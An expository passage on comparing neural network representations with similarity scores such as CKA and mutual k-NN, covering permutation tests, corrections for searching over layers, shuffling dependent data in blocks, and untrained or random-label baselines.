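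The corrected estimate of similarity between the two monkeys was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. ResNet18 and CORnet-S also matched IT less well than V1, but relative to the between-monkey scores, they did about equally well in all three areas. The older estimates for V4 and IT had still not converged when Chun and colleagues used every available electrode.

Debiased CKA gives zero for random matrices of any width, and Murphy and colleagues took this to mean that the number of units no longer affects the score. Chun and colleagues also object to this interpretation, because it holds only when the true similarity is zero. An error that multiplies the true similarity by some factor leaves zero unchanged, so a test on unrelated data cannot detect it. The objection is correct. Murphy and colleagues suspected that the debiased fMRI scores were small because the number of images was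 limited, but the limited number of voxels may also have contributed.

The right correction for comparing two artificial networks depends on whether one treats the recorded units as the whole layer or as a sample from it. Anyone who can run a network can record every unit in a layer, and Chun and colleagues treat such a layer as fully observed, so debiased CKA is the natural choice. If a researcher keeps only a random subset of units to save memory but wants to know about the whole layer, the second correction applies.

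Gröger and colleagues tested the estimator of Chun and colleagues on simulated layers that shared a signal but had independent noise in each unit. Its score stayed near the maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA, and fluctuated widely around zero on unrelated data. A difference in what the two estimators target is a likelier explanation than a failure to correct for width, which is how Gröger and colleagues interpret the result. In an unlimited population of such units, the independent noise would average out of the similarity between any two inputs, leaving only the shared signal, so a score near 1 is correct for the population. The correct score for the actual layer, including its noise, is lower.

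## Running a permutation test on a similarity score

A debiased score can still be high by chance, and most other scores have no correction formula. A permutation test, like the one on the toy models but with far more inputs, deals with both problems.

The idea comes from epidemiology. In the 1960s, researchers wanted to know whether leukaemia cases close together in space were also close together in time, which would point to an epidemic. According to Josse and Holmes, they drew one graph in early studies linking cases near each other in space and another linking cases near each other in time, then counted the links the two graphs shared, which is close to mutual k-NN. In 1967 Nathan Mantel compared the two tables of distances directly, much as RSA does, and obtained the null distribution by shuffling the cases.

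Statisticians later used the same shuffle for the RV coefficient. Machine learning researchers came to it through HSIC, the numerator of CKA. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues devised a significance test for HSIC in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (2007). *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) describes the permutation version, which follows Mantel's steps with a different score. Gröger and colleagues adapted the test to whole networks with many layers.

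### The procedure

1. Choose the inputs, the layers, the score and its settings (such as *k*) before looking at any results.
2. Compute the observed score *s*.
3. Put the rows of *Y* in a random order, leave *X* alone, and compute the score again. Do this *K* times.
4. Count the shuffles that score at least *s*, add 1, and divide by *K* + 1. This is the p-value.
5. Sort all *K* + 1 scores, including the observed one, from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(*K* + 1), rounded up, where α is usually 0.05.
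6. Subtract τ from *s* and divide by the maximum possible score minus τ. If the result is negative, replace it with zero. This is the calibrated score.

Suppose *K* is 199 and the observed score is 0.60. τ is then the 190th of the 200 sorted scores, say 0.52. If no shuffled score reaches 0.60, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.17, which means the observed score is about a sixth of the way from the chance threshold τ to a perfect match.

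Many statistical programs interpolate between neighbouring scores when they compute a threshold like τ. Gröger and colleagues instead set τ to one of the sorted scores, which guarantees that any calibrated score above zero has a p-value of at most α.

Replacing CKA with its square root does not change the p-value, which depends only on the ranking of the scores, but it does change the calibrated score. In the example, the square roots of 0.60 and 0.52 are 0.77 and 0.72, so the calibrated score rises from 0.17 to 0.19. A calibrated CKA of 0.17 and a calibrated mutual k-NN of 0.17 therefore may not indicate the same degree of similarity, even though the two scales have the same zero point and maximum.

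### Why the p-value is valid

If the null is true, the pairing of rows is arbitrary, so the original order of model B's rows is just one more random order. The observed score and the *K* shuffled scores are then exchangeable, which means that relabelling them would not change their joint distribution. If no two scores tie, the observed score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the highest) to *K* + 1. The p-value is this rank divided by *K* + 1, so

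$$P(p\le\alpha)=\frac{\lfloor\alpha(K+1)\rfloor}{K+1}\le\alpha$$

Ties can only raise the p-value, because step 4 counts a permuted score that equals the observed score as if it were higher. The proof makes no assumptions about layer width, the distribution of the activations or the formula for the score.

Many programs leave out the added 1. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that if one divides the count by *K* instead, the true rate of false positives is (⌊α*K*⌋ + 1)/(*K* + 1). With an α of 0.05, that is 9.5% for 20 shuffles and 5.5% for 200.

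P-values of exactly zero do more damage when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has a real effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero, and these stay significant after any correction for multiple testing. The same problem would arise when comparing models layer by layer. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, so testing every layer pair separately for 30 such pairs of models would also take about 30,000 tests.

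### Reporting the best of many layer pairs

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often score every pair and report the highest value, which inflates the result. If 20 comparisons between unrelated layers were independent and each had a 5% chance of passing its test, at least one would pass 64% of the time.

The maximum rises more when the null scores are more spread out. For independent, normally distributed scores, the highest of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 16,384 (the number of layer pairs for two models with 128 layers each) is about four standard deviations above it. Neighbouring layers in real networks resemble each other, so there are effectively fewer independent scores than layer pairs. Gröger and colleagues prove that, even with arbitrary dependence between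 layers, the expected maximum exceeds the mean by at most a constant times σ√(log *M*), where *M* is the number of layer pairs and σ bounds the spread of the scores.

Null scores for linear CKA have little scatter. The limiting distribution that Josse and Holmes give for roughly normal data implies a standard deviation of about √2/(*n* − 1), which is 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs, so four standard deviations are less than 0.01. Network depth can matter much more than this scatter because layers differ in their chance levels, and a search for the highest raw CKA favours pairs with high chance levels. A deeper model has more such pairs.

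The test can account for the search by repeating it for each shuffle. It applies the same random order to every layer of model B, scores all the layer pairs again, and keeps the maximum. The threshold and p-value then come from these *K* maxima and the observed maximum. The proof above still holds because it applies to any number computed from the data, including a maximum or another summary such as the average of the ten best pairs.

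Each shuffle has to use the same random order for all layers, because the layers of one model resemble each other and the shuffled data should keep that resemblance. Shuffling each layer separately would make the layers look more independent than they are. The null maxima would then usually be too high, and the test would miss real similarity.

Statisticians call this the maxT procedure. Gröger and colleagues credit it to a 1993 book by Westfall and Young on multiple testing and a 2002 paper by Nichols and Holmes on brain imaging, where the search runs over thousands of voxels. The same reasoning applies to any other choice a researcher makes by looking at the scores. Someone who tries five values of *k* and reports the best should try all five on every shuffle. A researcher can instead choose the layer pair on one set of inputs and test it on a fresh set, which needs no correction for the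 search.

A permutation test that uses the maximum raw CKA score across layer pairs can miss real similarity. Suppose one pair of layers has a chance level of 0.40 and no real similarity, while another has a chance level of 0.05 and scores 0.30. The second pair is far above chance, but the maximum comes from the first pair in both the real and the shuffled data, so the test doesn't detect the similarity. With debiased CKA, the first pair would score about zero and the second about 0.26, and the test would detect the similarity. It therefore makes sense to run the permutation test on debiased scores.

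### Tests on simulated data

Gröger and colleagues first tried the method on pairs of independent random matrices, some normally distributed and others heavy-tailed, with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units. With 200 shuffles and an α of 0.05, the test rejected the null in at most 5% of cases across the settings they tried, and the calibrated scores stayed at zero even where raw CKA was high. The proof guarantees this error rate when the rows are independent, as they were here, so the result confirms that the program works as intended.

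Tests on data with a shared signal are more informative. Gröger and colleagues added such a signal to both matrices and varied its strength, the amount of noise, and the number of dimensions it occupied (1, 5 or 10). The detection rate rose quickly with signal strength, and the test could detect signals with more dimensions through more noise. When the noise was too strong for the test to detect any signal, raw scores were still about 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

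To test the search over layers, they simulated pairs of models with 2 to 128 layers each. Every layer contained independent random numbers and had eight times as many units as there were inputs. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers. Calibrating the maximum itself removed this increase, but calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum did not. Unlike the layers of real networks, the simulated layers were independent of one another, so the experiment probably overstates how much adding layers raises the highest CKA by chance.

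### How many shuffles

With *K* shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*K* + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 shuffles. More shuffles make the result more stable. If the true p-value is 0.05, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.015 with 200 shuffles and 0.010 with 500. Gröger and colleagues repeated their calibration with 50 random seeds. The threshold settled at around 50 shuffles and the calibrated score at 100 to 200. They recommend at least 200.

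This is enough for one comparison but not always for many. The study by Gröger and colleagues has 204 pairs of vision and language models. Under a Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests, each pair would need a p-value of at most 0.05/204, or about 0.000245, which is possible only if *K* is at least 4,079. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, so every pair would fail however similar the models were.

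Gröger and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the pairs declared significant. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calibration to 204 pairs with 500 shuffles and describes the steps. The procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *j* for which the *j*-th p-value is at most 0.05·*j*/*m*, and declares the first *j* pairs significant. With 204 pairs and 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is large enough that no pair can pass unless at least nine do. That condition is easy to meet if most pairs are related, but a single related pair among 203 unrelated ones would probably go undetected.

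If all the pairs of models use the same inputs, maxT can also correct for the 204 comparisons, even with 199 shuffles. Each shuffle applies to every pair at once, and the largest scores from the shuffles set the threshold. The pairs should have similar chance levels, for the same reason the layers should.

A few methods estimate very small p-values without thousands of shuffles. *permApprox* (2026) fits a curve (a generalized Pareto distribution) to the upper tail of the shuffled scores and reads the p-value off it, with a constraint that keeps the p-value above zero. For the RV coefficient, and so for linear CKA, Josse and Holmes describe an approximation that needs no shuffles because it uses exact formulas for the mean, variance and skewness over all *n*! orders. *A Permutation-Free Kernel Independence Test* (2022) modifies HSIC so that its null distribution approaches a standard normal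 curve. These last two methods apply to a single comparison and do not by themselves account for a search over layers.

The running time depends on the score. CKA, RSA and mutual k-NN all use a table of similarities, distances or neighbours within each model. Shuffling only relabels the table's rows and columns, so a program can build it once and reuse it for every shuffle. CCA, SVCCA, PWCCA and Procrustes need a new matrix decomposition each time. On an older graphics card (an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti), Gröger and colleagues measured 20 milliseconds per layer pair for 200 shuffles of linear CKA, and 52 for mutual k-NN. At that speed, 204 pairs of 24-layer models would take about 40 minutes with linear CKA. Raising *K* from 200 to 4,079 for a Bonferroni correction would increase this to about 13 hours.

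### Which summary to report

The calibrated score is one of several ways to measure how far a score is above chance. Suppose the null scores in the earlier example have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.012.

| Summary | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score | (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) | 0.17 |
| Null-centered score | 0.60 − 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Chance-corrected score | (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) | 0.20 |
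| z-score | (0.60 − 0.50)/0.012 | 8.3 |

Gröger and colleagues compared all four on unrelated simulated data of increasing width. The first three worked well for every similarity score they tried. The z-score gave distorted results when the null distribution was skewed, as it is for CKA in wide layers. It is also the wrong measure of how similar two models are, because the scatter of the null scores shrinks as inputs are added. A CKA 0.10 above the null mean corresponds to a z-score of about 72 with 1,024 inputs and 290 with 4,096.

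The calibrated score depends on α, because a stricter α raises τ and lowers the score. It also sets everything below τ to zero, which distorts averages. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the null-centered score for these reasons. It averages over many pairs of models, and the average of null-centered scores is the average observed score minus the average chance level. But the maximum null-centered score falls as the chance level rises. With a chance level of 0.90, a perfect match gets only 0.10. If a paper reports the raw score, the null mean, τ and the p-value, readers can compute whichever of the first three summaries they prefer.

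### When rows depend on one another

The proof assumes that every order of the rows is equally likely under the null. This assumption fails for consecutive video frames, tokens from the same document and near-duplicate images, because the rows come in groups or sequences whose members resemble each other.

A comparison of two models might use 1,000 video frames, 100 from each of ten scenes. If the ten nearest neighbours of each frame in both models are the frames closest to it in time, mutual k-NN is 1, even if the models have nothing in common except that their outputs change little from one frame to the next. Shuffling the frames freely gives a chance level of 0.01, so the result looks like overwhelming evidence of a relationship.

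Ecologists ran into the same problem with Mantel's test. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated pairs of unrelated quantities that varied smoothly across a map, then measured both at the same 50 or 200 sites. When the quantities varied most smoothly, a test that should have given 5% false positives gave 25% to 40% with 50 sites. More data made the problem worse, and the rate reached 55% with 200 sites. They also paired simulated infection data with the real positions and elevations of 196 sites from a study of a parasitic worm in Cameroon, and found a false positive rate of 27.5%.

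Guillot and Rousset's explanation is that neighbouring sites tend to have similar values of each quantity. A free shuffle breaks the pairing between the quantities, as it should, but it also destroys the smoothness of the one it shuffles. The shuffled scores therefore vary much less than the scores of unrelated smooth quantities. In *Persistence is not Independence* (2026), which tests whether time series are independent, freely shuffling one set of 14 series gave null scores with a standard deviation about thirty times smaller than shuffling in blocks did.

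Shuffling in blocks means moving whole groups of rows while keeping the order within each group. In the video example, scene 3 of model B might take the place of scene 7, with its 100 frames still in sequence. Mutual k-NN stays at 1 after every such shuffle, so the observed score no longer looks significant. The blocks must be long enough that frames in different blocks are nearly independent, and they must have equal length so that they can be swapped. For text, it is often simpler to average the tokens of each document into one row and shuffle the documents.

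Permuting blocks also shows how few independent samples there may be. Four documents can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/24, or about 0.042, however many tokens the documents contain.

Gröger and colleagues also mention shuffling within blocks, which, like the within-category shuffle, tests for agreement beyond the grouping. This requires the rows within a block to be interchangeable. In the video example they are not, and within-scene shuffling would give a chance level of 0.10, still far below the score of 1 that smoothness alone produces. Near-duplicates can also inflate the score. If every image had one near-copy in the collection, almost any two models would have a mutual k-NN close to 1 at *k* = 1. One can delete the copies or keep each group of copies together as a block.

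For one long recording without natural breaks, researchers can slide one sequence against the other and move whatever falls off the end to the front. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) treats such time shifts as a special case of the permutation test. Waehner and colleagues used them to compare 14 models of electroencephalography (EEG) data, which were scalp recordings of brain activity from six people watching three hours of a television series. For each pair of models, they tried every possible shift, applied the same shift to all layers, and took the highest-scoring layer pair each time. All 78 pairs of EEG models from different families passed the test at the 5% level with mutual k-NN, and 75 passed with CKA.

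Mutual k-NN between the FEMBA family of EEG models and the vision model DINOv2 rose with the size of the EEG model, but the scores after shifting rose at a similar rate. Most of the increase therefore came from larger models producing smoother sequences, rather than from convergence. The method assumes that the recording's statistical properties stay roughly constant over time. Very short shifts leave the sequences almost aligned, which makes the test slightly conservative.

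The right shuffle depends on the data. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) compares four ways of breaking the link between a stimulus and a brain recording, and argues that each defines a different null hypothesis because each preserves different properties. A report of a permutation test should therefore state what the shuffle preserved as well as the number of shuffles.

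### What a rejection shows

With a valid shuffle, a small p-value shows that the two models' activations depend on each other in some way. A large p-value can occur even when they are dependent, because there may be too few inputs or the score may be unable to detect the relationship. For example, linear CKA can be zero for models with a purely nonlinear relationship. HSIC with a suitable kernel is zero only when the activations are independent, and *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (2020) proves that its permutation test detects any dependence if the sample is large enough.

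A test for dependence is very easy to pass for two networks that receive the same inputs. All 204 of the vision-language pairs passed, even though one model in each pair received images and the other received captions.

One simulation by Gröger and colleagues seems to contradict this. They fed the same random inputs to two unrelated random networks, found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero, and concluded that shared inputs alone don't produce calibrated similarity. I doubt this holds in general. If each network is a single random linear map from *m* independent input values to *d* units, a short calculation gives a true linear CKA of about *d*/(*d* + *m*). For 512 units and 3,072 input values, the number in a small colour photograph, this is 0.14, which a permutation test with 1,024 inputs would easily detect. The test would miss the similarity only if the inputs had hundreds of times as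 many independent dimensions as the layers had units. Real photographs have far fewer independent dimensions than pixels, because neighbouring pixels are so alike, and this raises the similarity further. Two untrained networks can therefore pass a permutation test and get a calibrated score well above zero.

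## Separating what was learned from what inputs and architecture give

When two untrained networks get a high score on the same photographs, the similarity is real. The first layer of each network takes weighted sums of the same pixels, and random weighted sums preserve much of the similarity between images. Let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the centered pixel values of two images, and let $w_u$ hold the weights of unit *u*, drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The layer's inner product for the two images, averaged over its *d* units, is

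$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{u=1}^{d}(w_u\cdot p_i)(w_u\cdot p_j)\;\approx\;p_i\cdot p_j$$

The random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of units in the layer. A second network with different random weights approximates the same inner products, so the two similarity tables become more alike as the layers get wider, even though no unit in one network has a counterpart in the other. For two random linear layers, the estimated CKA is *d*/(*d* + *m*), where *m* is the number of independent input values. The estimate also applies to real photographs if the participation ratio of the pixels replaces *m*. With 512 units and a participation ratio of 20, it gives a CKA of about 0.96.

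With a nonlinear layer, the similarity table approaches a different fixed function of the input similarities as the layer gets wider, and the next layer's table depends on that one in turn. Two very wide untrained networks with the same architecture therefore have nearly the same table at every depth.

Row permutation also removes this agreement, so isolating what training added requires a baseline that keeps the inputs paired and removes only part of what the models share.

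### What each baseline holds fixed

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks untrained | inputs, pairing, both architectures | all training |
| One network trained, one untrained | inputs, pairing, both architectures, one model's training | the other model's training |
| One network trained on random labels | inputs, pairing, architecture, training procedure | the true labels |
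| Raw pixels or token embeddings in place of one model | inputs, pairing | that model's later layers |
| Noise features in place of one model | number of inputs and units | all information about the inputs |
| Scrambled inputs to both trained models | both models, pairing, simple statistics of each input | the content of each input |
| Row permutation | each model's activations | the pairing |

The similarity score between two untrained networks measures how much agreement the inputs and architecture produce on their own. Subtracting it from the score between two trained networks may not isolate what was learned, because training can replace one kind of shared structure with another. A trained pair and an untrained pair could both score 0.5 even if the structure shared within one pair is absent from the other. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests for this. If this score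 is far below both of the others, the trained networks share structure that untrained networks lack.

For vision models, pixels are a baseline that involves no network. For language models, the usual counterpart is the token embedding, the vector a model looks up for each piece of text before its first layer. These vectors are learned in training, so they already contain learned similarities between words. Word counts, or a random vector for each token, give a baseline without learning.

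Noise features show only what unrelated numbers would score, and row permutation is the better tool for that.

Scrambling the contents of inputs is easy to confuse with shuffling their pairing, which leaves every photograph intact but mismatches the rows. One can scramble a photograph by cutting it into tiles, rearranging them, and giving both models the same rearranged picture. This keeps the colours and overall brightness but mostly destroys the objects, and the rows still match. For text, shuffling the words within each document keeps the vocabulary and removes the word order. A score that stays high after shuffling the pairing has a high chance level. If the score falls after shuffling the pairing but stays high after scrambling, the models do share something, but colour or vocabulary may be enough to produce it. A fall after scrambling is harder to interpret, because the models never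 saw such inputs in training and may process them abnormally.

Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, used both kinds of control when comparing image networks with fMRI recordings. One reassigned the rows of network features to different photographs. The other divided each network's feature map into a grid and rearranged the cells differently for every photograph. The second scrambles the network's output, so the network still receives an ordinary picture and only the information about where things were is lost.

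Replacing the inputs with noise is the extreme version of scrambling them. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports this control for four models that read both images and text. With noise inputs, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 64–88% to 26–42%, but the alignment score in the middle layers, the cosine of the smallest angle between two subspaces, was still between 0.75 and 0.99. With both noise inputs and random weights, the score was between 0.62 and 0.74. The paper concludes that the inflated score comes from the trained weights and is not a generic property of the architecture. That is right about the increase over random weights, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.35, but random weights already produced most of the score in every model.

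### Building the untrained network

An untrained baseline can use either the trained network's own starting weights or a fresh random draw. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) found that the first layer of a trained ResNet can have a CKA of nearly 1 with the same layer at initialization. Such a score measures how far training moved the layer. A fresh draw is the better baseline for comparing separately trained models, since those models do not share starting weights either.

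Another choice is how to set batch normalization, which many image networks use to rescale each unit with a mean and variance collected during training. An untrained network has no collected values, so the software uses a default mean of 0 and variance of 1. Leutenegger tested one untrained network with these defaults and another that had first processed 50 batches of images to collect the values, without changing its weights.

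Preprocessing also affects these comparisons. Leutenegger's *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reported that an untrained network resembled the primary visual cortex more than a trained one did. In a follow-up, Leutenegger tried 28 combinations of analysis choices on the same THINGS recordings. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5, the trained network in 9, and neither in 14. On a second dataset with eight people, normalized in the standard way, none of the 28 combinations favoured the untrained network.

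The original analysis used RSA with correlation distance, without centering the network's units or removing the average response pattern from the voxels. Under those conditions, both tables of distances were dominated by the overall strength of the response to each image, which in V1 follows image contrast. With the average pattern left in the second dataset, the untrained network led by 0.116. Removing response strength from both tables changed the lead to −0.009.

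Leutenegger also included a baseline that used only local brightness and contrast, with no network. With regression, this baseline predicted the V1 recordings better than every network did in both datasets. A trained network that beats an untrained one may therefore still predict recordings less well than two simple measurements of the image.

### Regressing out input similarity

One can also try to remove the inputs' contribution from the similarity score itself, rather than compare the score with a baseline. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. To motivate it, they took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and made two random networks from it by adding strong noise to every weight, using different noise for each network. On 20 photographs from CIFAR-10,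 the first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

Their explanation is that the similarity between inputs is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things agree without any direct link between them. Let *K* be one model's table of similarities and $K_0$ the table computed in the same way from the pixels. The method fits *K* as a multiple of $K_0$ and keeps the remainder:

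$$\tilde K=K-\hat\alpha K_0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(K_0)_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(K_0)_{ij}^2}$$

Each model has its own $\hat\alpha$, and the deconfounded CKA (dCKA) is the CKA of the two remainders. In the example, dCKA reversed the order of the two pairs, with 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair.

Suppose the toy models see photographs in which both animals stand on grass and both vehicles on a grey road, with no other differences. After centering, the pixels reduce to one column with the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the regression gives $\hat\alpha = 4$ for both models. Subtracting $4K_0$ removes the distinction between animals and vehicles from both tables and leaves the second distinction, which the models do not share. Similarity falls from a CKA of 0.94 to a dCKA of 0.

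On real data, the subtraction can leave a table with negative eigenvalues, which no table of inner products has. Cui and colleagues drop the negative part and rescale the rest. Rescaling doesn't affect CKA, but dropping the negative part can bring back some of the input similarity. The full remainder's inner product with $K_0$ is exactly zero, but that of the part they keep is zero or positive. Taking the cosine between the two full remainders avoids this problem and works even when some eigenvalues are negative.

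The RSA version applies the same formula to distances and then correlates the ranks. Because distances are all positive and the regression has no intercept, the residuals can still correlate with the input distances. Adding an intercept makes the Pearson correlation between them zero.

The example with 20 photographs is also too small to show how much similarity remains between the random networks. Cui and colleagues use the ordinary estimator of CKA, whose chance level depends on the participation ratio. If each remainder has a participation ratio of 8, the chance level with 20 inputs is 8/19, or 0.42, which is nearly equal to the 0.43.

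The main experiment compared the ImageNet network with 50 ResNets trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, using the full CIFAR-10 test set. The measure was how many of these 50 pairs scored above the 95% range for pairs of random networks. The random networks had either strong noise added to their weights or their trained weights shuffled within each layer.

| Block of layers | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled weights | dCKA, noise | dCKA, shuffled weights |
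|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In block 3, ordinary CKA separates either all the trained pairs from the random ones or none of them, depending only on the method used to make the random networks. Deconfounded CKA (dCKA) gives nearly the same result with both methods. Deconfounding also helps RSA, raising the average share of pairs it detects against the noise networks from 2% to 25%.

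However, nobody knows the right answer in this test. Cui and colleagues assume that networks trained on two collections of photographs learn similar early features, and count detecting similarity as a success. They suggest that detection fails in the later blocks because the two collections have different classes.

Three further tests gave uneven results:

- They added increasing noise to a trained network and checked whether the score ranked the noisier copies as less similar across 19 kinds of image corruption. The share of clear, correct rankings rose from 18% with CKA to 29% with dCKA.
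- They fine-tuned a language model on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, expecting a language further from English to change the model more. The rank correlation between language similarity and CKA was −0.23, and with dCKA it was 0.72. This is the largest improvement in the paper, but it rests on only four languages.
- They checked whether networks with similar representations also had similar accuracy on corrupted images. The correlation rose only from 0.139 to 0.145.

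### What the regression may wrongly remove or keep

The main objection to deconfounding is that the regression removes similarity that matches the inputs, whether or not the models learned it. If both toy models had learned from labels to tell animals from vehicles, the subtraction would remove the resulting similarity just as completely, because the backgrounds happen to follow the same division. Real photographs have the same problem on a smaller scale. Ships and aeroplanes often appear against blue, so if a network has learned to group them by what they are, its similarities will partly match those between the pixels. A fall from CKA to dCKA therefore shows that the models' agreement overlaps with pixel similarity, but not that the agreement is unlearned.

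Cui and colleagues accept part of this. They write that input similarity can be worth keeping in some neuroscience applications, and that on a single dataset dCKA should lead to mostly the same conclusions as CKA. In their check, both scores matched corresponding layers across networks with different starting weights. They recommend deconfounding mainly for comparisons across different kinds of data, as in transfer learning.

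The regression can also remove too little. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, so even with random weights it can respond similarly to two pictures of gravel whose pixels don't match at any given position. The regression leaves this similarity in the score because inner products between pixels miss it. Cui and colleagues found that a straight-line fit to pixel similarity did about as well as a curved one, especially in the early layers, but neither would capture the similarity between the gravel pictures. They also tried regressing out the previous layer's table instead of the pixels' table. This detected more trained pairs in deep blocks, but it discards whatever the earlier layers learned. Another option would be to regress out the table of an untrained network with the same architecture, which reflects both what random filters extract and what the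 pixels have in common.

None of these choices avoids the first objection, so dCKA is most useful next to the raw score and an untrained baseline.

### A network that learned only to memorize

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, used a baseline that went through training but could learn nothing general about the classes. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another with random labels, which it could only memorize, and left a third untrained. (The paper also has a theorem about moving a subset of the inputs, which concerns a different weakness of CKA.)

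In the early layers, the network trained on correct labels had a relatively high CKA with both of the others. But Davari and colleagues found that the filters in the first two layers differed drastically across the three networks. They conclude that a high CKA between early layers doesn't mean the features are similar or equally useful.

The pictures of filters are the weaker evidence. CKA ignores rotations, so two layers can have identical similarity tables even if their filters look nothing alike. Davari and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on each layer's activations, which confirmed that the layers were not equally useful. This is better evidence because a linear classifier can undo a rotation.

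A network trained on random labels is a useful baseline because training can make networks more similar in ways unrelated to the task, for example by changing the scale of common image patterns. Comparing two untrained networks measures only the similarity that exists before training. If two networks trained on correct labels are no more similar to each other than to a network that memorized random labels, their similarity is not evidence that either learned the classes.

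### Three untrained baselines that seem to disagree

Recent studies have run untrained controls on modern image models, and their results look very different from those of Cui and colleagues. In the most informative of these, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) recorded the next-to-last layer's activations in 162 vision models for 22,248 photographs of objects. They broke each model's table of similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions. A dimension might, for example, have high values for pictures of food and values near zero for everything else. They then paired the dimensions of every two models one to one. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other models, calibrated by row permutation.

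In Mahner and colleagues' study, trained models had a mean universality of 0.196. The controls scored much lower against the trained models: 0.030 for random noise, 0.031 for the pixels, and 0.047 for untrained versions of 79 architectures. But the untrained networks had a mean of 0.223 when scored against each other. A permutation-calibrated score alone would therefore have made them look at least as universal as trained ones. The low score between the two groups shows that the dimensions trained models share are different from those untrained networks share.

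The figures of 0.196 and 0.223 do not show that training reduces agreement, because the trained models differ in data and objectives as well as architecture, while the untrained networks differ only in architecture and random weights. The trained models include 25 networks that each learned a different visual task. These had low universality, with averages of 0.05 to 0.12 for groups of related tasks.

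Mahner and colleagues attribute the noise floor, a mean calibrated score of 0.030, to the 5% of chance matches that exceed the permutation threshold. Those matches would need to average 0.6 to produce that mean, which seems far too high for noise, so something else in the procedure probably contributes. The controls still show how low unlearned features score against trained models.

Untrained networks with higher universality among themselves were better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (*r* = 0.67). Their average accuracy was only 35%, however, compared with 33% for guessing and 44% for trained models. Universality among untrained networks had almost no relation to how well they predicted recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex (*r* = 0.06), whereas the correlation for trained models was 0.74.

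Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, report a far larger gap between trained and random networks. They want to detect tampered image models by checking whether these still agree with other models, so they first measured how well eight ordinary models agree. Their main score, CKNNA, is a version of CKA that counts only near neighbours. Randomly initialized versions of these models scored below 0.01, and the trained models were 30 to 100 times more aligned on both CKNNA and ordinary CKA.

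| Study | Layer | Inputs | Score | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | first | 20 CIFAR-10 photographs | linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Mahner and colleagues | next to last | 22,248 photographs of objects | calibrated match of dimensions | 0.223 with each other, 0.047 with trained models | 0.196 |
| Chen and colleagues | one overall vector per image | ImageNet photographs | CKNNA with 10 neighbours | below 0.01 | 30 to 100 times higher |

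A ratio exaggerates the contrast between trained and random networks. Neither score can exceed 1, so a ratio of 30 is possible only if the random networks score 0.033 or less. When their score is that close to zero, a small change in it has a large effect on the ratio. Lowering it from 0.010 to 0.003, for example, would more than triple the ratio.

The layer accounts for part of the difference. A first layer has done little to the pixels, so two random first layers keep nearly the same similarities from them, while an overall image vector comes after many more steps. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained networks of Mahner and colleagues matched each other in the next-to-last layer. The difference also depends on which networks are paired. Cui and colleagues compared random networks of one architecture, which approach the same table as they get wider, whereas different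 architectures can approach different tables.

The choice of similarity score matters because random weights change which images are nearest neighbours more easily than they change the overall pattern of similarities. With 512 units, the random error in each similarity is several percent of the product of the two images' vector lengths. That error barely affects a contrast between bright and dark images, which can dominate CKA, but it can easily change which ten of several thousand images are nearest. This would lower CKNNA but not CKA, so it cannot explain why Chen and colleagues found a similar ratio with both.

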